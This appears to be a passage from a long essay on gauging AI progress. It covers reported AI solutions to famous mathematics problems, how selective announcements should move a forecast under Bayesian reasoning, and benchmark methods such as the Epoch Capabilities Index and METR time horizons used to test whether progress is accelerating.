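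But the rise may have happened because AI became better at mathematics, because more mathematicians tried it, or because those already using it started to say so. In June, for example, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics called for transparency about the use of AI.

The last column of the table, disclosed language help, allows a rough correction. It rose by a factor of about 4.6. AI could already polish English well in March, so this rise mostly reflects wider adoption and greater openness. If those two influences affected substantive use equally, they would leave a factor of about 2.2 of its tenfold rise unexplained. Better AI could account for that, but so could mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose that AI had found their proof.

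The census is a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. Among papers with substantive AI use, Jin and colleagues found 717 records of named open problems and classified 71% of them as fully resolved, based on what the authors wrote. A mathematician who spends a week failing to solve a problem with ChatGPT doesn't usually write a paper about it, so the total number of attempts is unknown, as it is with a company's announcement.

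Some of the records aren't open problems. The fifty oldest "resolved" ones include the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, both proved in the mid-twentieth century. The papers probably contain Lean translations of the known proofs. Jin and colleagues hadn't finished checking the AI model's classifications by hand.

### One, ten, a hundred, 372

While success rates on these tests were low, companies announced several results that few mathematicians had expected. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked and explained the argument. Bloom had criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress, but he and Adamczewski called this and two other solutions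 to famous Erdős problems a "watershed moment".

In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. Other researchers confirmed the counterexample by computer within a day. Liu adds that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample doesn't settle.

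OpenAI's ten results followed on 1 August, all with Lean proofs. In September, the company proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Some mathematicians consider this problem easier than the version without a force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof for the unforced version in November.

The Navier–Stokes work illustrates several of Tao's complaints. OpenAI did say that it had attempted all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Its agents found the Navier–Stokes solution after about 88 hours. But according to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI had started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster, who had been putting his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool for most of a year, asked whether the company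 had trained the model on them. He says he got no answer.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. This time it disclosed more about the attempts behind them, including the number of problems it had given the model, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports as about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, worked out what the release contained four days later. A chronicler could have chosen any of several headline numbers from it:

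| What is counted | Number | Share of about 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 | – |
| Problems with some result | 372 | 9% |
| Problems that OpenAI counts as fully solved | About 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | About 156 | 4% |

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI may have chosen easier problems the first time. But anyone who applied the earlier rate to the new list would have expected 1,800 results.

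Counting failures also raises the estimated cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the nearly eleven attempts behind each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 in total. The upper end is close to the $10,000 per solution that Adamczewski and Bloom calculated for Astra.

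The release partly answers the complaint about human help. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The company published its prompts for only ten results.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. Some results also depend on others in the same release, so an error in one manuscript could remove several entries from a tally. The release's most important result in computability theory, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the 372 groups of results, lists such dependencies among the places where human checking would matter most.

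A Lean certificate settles whether a proof is correct, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that volunteers had made 511 corrections to a public library of 3,604 formal statements, or about one for every seven statements. The risk of a mismatch is small for OpenAI's most striking result, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition.

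The apparent acceleration in OpenAI's totals reflects a better model, more attempts and a lower threshold for publication, and nobody outside the company can separate these effects. OpenAI announced one solved problem in May, ten on 1 August, more than a hundred on 21 September and 372 results on 6 October. Some of the growth was real, because OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training a stronger model on 28 August. But the August release was, in OpenAI's words, a "selection of ten results", while the October release included partial solutions and came from thousands of attempts.

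### Why the tests missed what AI could do

Despite their faults, the announcements gave the better picture of the hardest problem AI can solve under the best conditions anyone has tried. OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis showed that the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, can't lie in the outer quarter of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it an intermediate result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis. Earlier in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory.

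September's 3% was a poor guide to how hard a problem AI could solve by November. A $300 limit suits a fair comparison between models, but companies looking for a famous result can spend far more. In *OEIS Open*, each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran a large swarm of agents for days, and its Riemann result was an exception to the three-hour procedure it used for most of the October release. Alpöge also guided Claude towards the Riemann proof, and the rules of *FrontierMath Erdős* would have forbidden that guidance.

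Companies can also try their newest models months before outsiders can test them. OpenAI began training the model behind the October release in the same month that Bloom's list was fixed. One of its proofs concerns a problem that *What the Machine Invented* calls Erdős's reciprocal-sum conjecture. This appears to be number 3 on Bloom's site, one of the 63 conjectures that Astra had failed to resolve in *FrontierMath Erdős* a few weeks earlier.

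## How far should a piece of AI news move a forecast?

When a company announces that its AI has solved a problem, how far forecasters should move their forecasts depends partly on how many attempts failed. They can use probability theory to work out how much difference this makes.

The calculation starts with two rival hypotheses and the odds that a forecaster gives them before reading the news. She asks how probable the news would be if the first were true, and how probable if the second were. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which she uses to adjust her odds:

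*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the news should not change the forecast, however exciting it is. If the ratio is 5, even odds become 5 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 83%.

### One success out of how many?

Suppose a forecaster thinks progress in some field is equally likely to be fast or slow. AI succeeds on 10% of attempts at a certain kind of problem if progress is fast, and on 2% if it's slow. (Both rates are made up, though the lower one is close to the 1 to 2% reported for AI tools on the open Erdős problems.) She draws one attempt at random from a laboratory's records and finds a success. A success is five times as likely if progress is fast, so her probability that progress is fast rises from 50% to 83%.

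Now suppose that the laboratory made 100 attempts and would have announced any success, and that she reads only that AI succeeded. Under the fast hypothesis, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. Under the slow one, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The laboratory would probably have had something to announce in either case, so the ratio is only 1.15, and her probability for the fast hypothesis rises from 50% to about 54%.

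If she knew about the 100 attempts and the laboratory announced nothing, she would learn far more, because the silence would favour the slow hypothesis by about 5,000 to 1.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if fast | Chance of a success if slow | Ratio after an announcement | Even odds become | Ratio for "slow" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 5 | 83% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 3.6 | 78% | 2.3 |
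| 30 | 96% | 45% | 2.1 | 68% | 13 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 1.15 | 54% | About 5,000 |

Readers usually don't know how many attempts a laboratory made. If the forecaster thinks 1 and 100 attempts are equally likely, the ratio is about 1.24 and her probability rises to 55%. This is much closer to the result for 100 attempts than to the result for one, because a laboratory that tries 100 times is much more likely to have a success to announce.

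A full count would be much more useful. Ten successes in 100 attempts would favour the fast hypothesis by about 4,600 to 1, and two would favour the slow one by about 170 to 1. Five would barely change her forecast. A company that publishes its number of attempts can therefore change a forecast far more than one that publishes another success.

Weak items can still add up. If ten laboratories each made 100 independent attempts and all ten announced a success, the combined ratio would be about 4. But if one laboratory tried 100 times without success, its result would outweigh the other nine. In practice, outsiders can rarely distinguish a laboratory that failed from one that never tried.

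The ratio also depends on which hypotheses the forecaster is comparing. The Riemann proof was powerful evidence against the view that AI couldn't do mathematics that difficult. But suppose she is comparing steady rapid progress with accelerating progress. If she would have given the proof a 40% chance of arriving by November under steady progress and 50% under acceleration, the ratio is only 1.25.

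### Why the speaker chose those words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, used a coin to explain this kind of selection in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin comes up heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third, and both are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer to how far this should move a listener is that it could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those three flips. Here are three possibilities:

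| What the speaker was doing | Likelihood ratio for a heads-biased coin | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported them, whatever they were | 8 | 89% |
| Would name three heads whenever there were at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Named every head | 1/16 | 6% |

In the last case, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails.

A newsletter that runs its three best stories every week will have three stories whether progress is fast or slow, so the number of stories is little evidence of the pace. In a tally that tries to record every success, a month with unusually few entries is evidence of slow progress, even though every entry is a success.

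Yudkowsky considers a salesman who must say only true things but can leave things out. Courts deal with this problem by hearing from both sides, which he thinks is almost as good as one curious investigator, at least when there are only two possible answers. A reader could get some of the same benefit by following one newsletter by an enthusiast and another by a sceptic. This approach works less well for AI, because there are more than two views about its future and both newsletters may miss the same unpublished failures.

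He warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side can't assume that an opponent is hiding better ones. A sceptic who dismisses all of Anthropic's announcements because Anthropic chose them makes this mistake. In the example with 100 attempts, an announcement should still move a forecast slightly.

To judge how far a news item should move a forecast, a reader needs some idea of the chronicler's rule for selecting items, which few chroniclers state. Abram Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* argues that filtered evidence also causes mathematical problems for the standard Bayesian account of belief. For everyday forecasting, a reader can try two or three plausible selection rules and see whether the forecast changes much.

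### Impressive results that everyone expected

A forecaster also has to allow for what she already expected. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky sets out a consequence of probability theory. For a hypothesis H and possible evidence E,

*P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)*

A forecaster's present belief must equal the average of her possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. If she expects new evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

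The example of the laboratory with 100 attempts illustrates this rule. Before hearing any news, the forecaster should put the chance of an announcement at about 93%. An announcement would raise her belief in fast progress from 50% to 54%, while silence, which has a 7% chance, would lower it to 0.02%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall balance exactly. Someone who reads only announcements will raise her estimate after each one but never lower it after silence, so her confidence will drift upwards even if progress is slow.

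Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the principle to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that people became much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model came out, although many had expected models to improve. He was writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts of progress.

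Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a model of the future, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. If it isn't, she will say 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be

*0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%*

If asked today, though, she might say 10%, because GPT-6 seems distant and abstract. Or she might guess that an impressive GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% overall. She could then agree that, if GPT-6 proves scary smart, she will sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, because she expects it to be worth $20 at that point. When the model arrives and her estimate jumps to 50%, she has to sell the ticket for $30 even though she now values it at $50.

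A forecaster who expects to be alarmed by a future AI advance should become somewhat more alarmed now. How much more depends on how probable the advance is and whether the later alarm would be reasonable. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a fear of flying, who knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now, because she has good reason to distrust her later one. Carlsmith trusts his future self more about AI, because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement.

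Only the difference between ordinary news and what a forecaster expected should change her forecast. If she expected a new model to score 70% on a test and it scores 72%, a newsletter can truthfully report a record, but the result is only slightly better than she expected. If it scores 60%, the newsletter might also report a record, but she should become less confident in fast progress. She can still learn from a result that matches her prediction if she was unsure of it.

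Carlsmith also shows that a forecaster should see at most a 50% chance that her probability for something will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Suppose she says 10% today but sees a 60% chance that she will later say 20%. Even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, it would average 12%, so 10% is too low.

He had broken this rule himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, but soon more than doubled it. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then, so the 5% implied that he would feel about 92% sure that things would be fine if he saw such systems. On reflection, he didn't expect to feel that sure.

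Changing your mind in a predictable direction can be reasonable, however. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so after a mile. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. The chance of seeing the sign, which would lower their estimate to zero, balances this small, predictable increase. Somebody who thinks that AI will probably keep improving, but might stall, can likewise expect to grow somewhat more confident with each year of continued progress.

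Carlsmith adds that people shouldn't keep an old estimate just to be consistent. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks the evidence supports 10% should admit the error and use the new number.

### Frequent small changes

Most daily AI news is weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A reader of AI digests who does the same will revise a forecast too much after a routine product launch and too little after a result that rules something out.

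One symptom of overreaction is a forecast that keeps swinging back and forth. A reader of Carlsmith's essay worked out how unlikely this should be for someone who reasons correctly. If her estimate is 20%, the chance that it will rise to 30% can be at most two-thirds. From 30%, the chance of a return to 20% is at most seven-eighths. Ten complete swings in a row should therefore have a probability of no more than

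*(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%*

Someone who changes her mind about the singularity like this every few days is probably responding to the tone of the news.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a statistical test. If a person updates correctly, her beliefs must move, on average, by as much as her uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, *p*, and uncertainty as *p* × (1 − *p*). At 20%, her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If she goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times, she makes 20 changes of 0.1, for a total movement of 20 × 0.1², or 0.20. That is more than the uncertainty she started with, yet she is back at 20% and no more certain than before. A single such record could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many questions would be strong evidence of overreaction.

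Forecasters don't need to avoid the news. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, won a four-year tournament on forecasting world events run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It found that its most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker forecasters tended to confirm their first estimates or to revise them rarely and by a lot. This is a correlation, and people who update often may also be better informed, so a poor forecaster wouldn't necessarily improve by copying the habit. But the pattern is consistent with the arithmetic of updating, because most news has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and only an occasional item justifies a large change.

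A forecaster can avoid overreacting to news she saw coming by writing down what she expects before she opens an AI newsletter. If she gave a major mathematical result a 70% chance of appearing this month, she has already allowed for most of the effect of reading about one.

### Waiting for an alarm

Single news items deserve little weight, and Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event before the arrival of advanced AI will make it clear to everyone that it is close.

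Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky thinks that people were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by letting everyone know that everyone else knows it's acceptable to leave, even though, in his view, an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

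Yudkowsky expected the signs of advanced AI to be ambiguous, because someone could always find another explanation for them. People don't know in advance which tasks need real intelligence, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated. He thought that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that a computer could play chess without general techniques. He took AlphaGo's victories at Go more seriously because its methods were more general. A likelihood ratio for this kind of news compares the explanation that AI has improved with the explanation that the task was easier than people thought, and both would produce the same headline.

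Yudkowsky argued that experts' assurances that a technology is far off don't help much. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he acknowledged that others had said "fifty years" and been right. But he argued that experts say much the same thing whether the technology is near or far off, so the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1.

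He had tried to get something more informative from a panel of AI researchers, most of whom agreed that general AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One answer was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which the best recent result was 50 to 60%. Within months, a new system had reached about 70%, which didn't prove the prediction wrong but made it look much less safe.

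Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she doubted that they need a fire alarm or are waiting for one. Even for fires, alarms don't reliably produce the effect that Yudkowsky described. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks real alarms work in several ways, such as waking people up, making an unbearable noise and giving nervous people something more objective to point to than their own sense of smell.

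In her account, groups usually become concerned by degrees. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another goes to look, and their reports make it easier for a third to speak up. Scientists' concern about genetic engineering grew this way, from a few worried researchers to a major conference, and she couldn't identify a single decisive alarm for the ozone hole or climate change. If she is right, people who learn that there will be no alarm for AI should keep reading the evidence and allow for a bias towards looking calm, rather than jump from doing nothing to acting as if they had heard an alarm.

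Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. By 2026, people looking at much the same public evidence still gave very different probabilities that AI would soon automate its own research, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But concern about AI had also grown a great deal without any single agreed alarm, as Grace would have expected.

In April 2022, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) responded to a single week's news by calling on the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to raise the alarm. The post cited three new results, including Google's PaLM language model, and put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Within days, its author called it "rash and ill-conceived" and withdrew the call to action, but not the probability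 estimate.

A commenter pointed out that announcements tend to cluster before big AI conferences, though he couldn't find a deadline that clearly explained this cluster. Chance alone can also produce clusters. If 26 major results arrive at random over a year, there is about a 53% chance that at least one week will contain three or more. A reader who treats such a week as a sign of acceleration will have a false alarm in about half of all years, even if the pace never changes.

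Another commenter had the opposite problem. About 15 years earlier, he had expected human-level AI in 60 to 90 years. He shortened that to 40 to 60 after AlphaGo and 15 to 30 after GPT-2, and by 2022 he put most of his probability on 2 to 15. Three large revisions in the same direction suggest that the first two were too small. He wrote that the week's papers hadn't surprised him and had only reinforced his view.

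### Language models that read the news

Researchers can test the effect of news on AI forecasters more directly than on people, because they can give a model the same question with different articles. The results so far are mixed.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that news helped models understand a question's time frame and pick up relevant signals. News also led them to give recent events too much weight compared with longer trends, and to abandon correct answers because of rumours. In one case, a model was asked about an academic programme called MATS, but its search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and it answered "no" about the wrong event.

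Having more news doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares small models given only the latest news item on a question with models given every item in order. The full history brought no consistent improvement. With it, the two larger models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, often became worse at judging whether a forecast should go up or down. They also became more likely to change a forecast when human forecasters had not changed theirs, a mistake much like the one people make with weak signals.

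Repeated claims can move a forecast too far. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested three forecasting systems on 500 questions with known answers, after adding misleading articles to the news they searched. The more of these articles a system read, the further its forecast moved, and the claimed publisher made no difference. Ten articles that repeat one claim should count as little more than one article, because they aren't independent, but the systems treated each copy as further evidence.

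Those systems also used models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may handle repeated news better. Anyone using a model to forecast from a news archive can test this by running each question three times: without news, with one article per event, and with every article. If the third forecast differs much from the second, the model is probably treating repeated coverage of the same event as new evidence.

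## How do benchmark trends test for acceleration?

Forecasters who give news stories little weight need other evidence about the pace of AI. Individual benchmarks saturate, often within a year or two, so researchers track longer trends with a capabilities index or time horizons.

### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing people who have taken different tests. In its standard form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

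*chance of success = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the gap between them into a probability of success, which is 50% when they are equal. The task's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that probability rises with ability. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model two units below it succeeds 12%. If *a* is 2, a gap of one unit has the same effect.

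Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the formula to whole benchmarks, because developers often publish a total score without the results for each question. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then found the ability of each model and the difficulty and discrimination of each benchmark that best reproduced those scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in any trend over time.

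Models that have taken more than one test link the tests together. Suppose discrimination is 1 for both tests in this example. Model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 88%, so B is two units better than A. On a harder test, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, so C is two units better than B. C is therefore four units better than A, even if A never took the hard test and C never took the easy one.

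The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI's published index now combines 41 benchmarks and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best models improved on this scale by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The scores of individual models are uncertain. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a range of 115 to 133, which covers more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

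### Measuring ability in hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the other approach. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)*

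The agent's ability is α, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, an agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

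*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's latest fit to these tasks as 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

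METR's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 mostly because METR changed the tasks. Both estimates cover largely the same models over the same period, yet progress looked about 26% faster with the new tasks. The estimates have wide, overlapping ranges, so the difference may be partly chance. But a speed-up of that size in METR's trend could come from its choice of tasks.

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. The people whose times METR uses are new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new freelancer than for someone who knows the project. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the set has too few tasks that the best models fail. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16%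 of the runs that the automatic scoring had counted as successes.

METR chooses which models to test and advises readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones. Its chart is therefore selective, as a chronicle is, but METR applies the same procedure to every model it tests.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. Some plausible errors changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon, for example, leaves the doubling time unchanged.

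One possible error wouldn't cancel out in this way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. Newer models would then get horizons that were too short, and METR would underestimate the pace of progress. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

By April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete (Lee, 2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

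### Eight curves and four measures

A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a straight line, even if its bends are only noise, so finding a bend isn't enough to show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted results left out of the fitting.

They used four measures of progress. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They built another from several mathematics benchmarks, using the item response formula on individual questions. The fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They then fitted eight curves to each measure:

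| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new constant rate, or both |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | Constant rate, or one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
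| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rate keeps rising, eventually very fast |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability on a particular date |

The last formula has the same shape as Korotayev's curve for historic milestones. The researchers had taken logarithms of METR's horizons, so a single straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means a shrinking one.

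For the Epoch index, they first fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. They then added the next result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. They judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance. They also checked whether leaving out one model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve predicted best.

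Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and a separate line to other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On any one measure, though, several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the results didn't establish a growth rate.

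WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single trend line predicted its scores best. It allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. Only about a year of the WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

This is strong evidence that progress on the other three measures sped up in or around 2024, but weaker evidence about the cause. Companies began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at about the same time, so "reasoning" is a label for several changes. A forecaster in June 2024 also couldn't have drawn the second line, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September.

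### When companies release models more often

The researchers repeated their analysis with the data arranged in different ways, partly to allow for changes in how often companies release models. Suppose AI ability rises by one point every month, and a company releases a new model every six months for two years, then every month.

| Year | New records | Average score of the best released model | Average score with interpolation |
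|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 29.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 12 | 41.5 | 42 |

The number of releases is six times as high in the third year as in the second. Tracking the best released model on each day is a better measure, but its average score rises by 12 points, then 14.5, then 12 from one year to the next. The apparent speed-up in the middle comes from the release schedule, because the best public model is on average three months out of date with two releases a year and only about two weeks out of date with monthly releases.

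Daily interpolation removes this effect by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day. The average then rises 12 points every year. Newsletters and timelines that list releases have no equivalent correction.

Interpolation can fill the gap after one record only once the next is set, so it works better for studying the past than for judging the latest month. It also cannot correct for companies shortening the wait between finishing a model and releasing it.

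### A smoke detector with many false alarms

If AI starts to speed up AI research, governments and companies will want to know within months. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect such an acceleration with an index, using simulated data in which they knew when it began. A typical run had hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a quarter of the benchmarks. The models' ability rose at a constant rate until 2027 and then twice as fast.

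Researchers calculated the index from simulated scores and fitted a line with one break, without specifying where the break was. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line was sufficiently steeper after the break. With realistic noise and every model speeding up, detection took two to three months. Raising the noise from half its usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

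The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 (1/0.38), enough to raise a forecaster's probability of a doubling from 10% to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

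When run on real scores, the method put the break in April 2024 and estimated that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the twofold threshold. A lower threshold would have caught this change but also raised more false alarms.

### Two technologies that look like one exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accept that recent gains were large but doubt that they belong to an exponential trend. They argue that METR's chart combines two technologies. Ordinary language models improved quickly as companies trained larger ones on more data, and then began to level off. Reasoning arrived just in time to keep the total rising. Their model multiplies the two:

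*horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)*

In the two-part model, base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve. Multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points provably gives exponential growth at first, then slower growth as each technology levels off, and finally a plateau. When fitted to METR's data, the model has turning points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens.

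Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, and its turning point was 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted their curve directly to the horizons, so a few recent models with long horizons counted most, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

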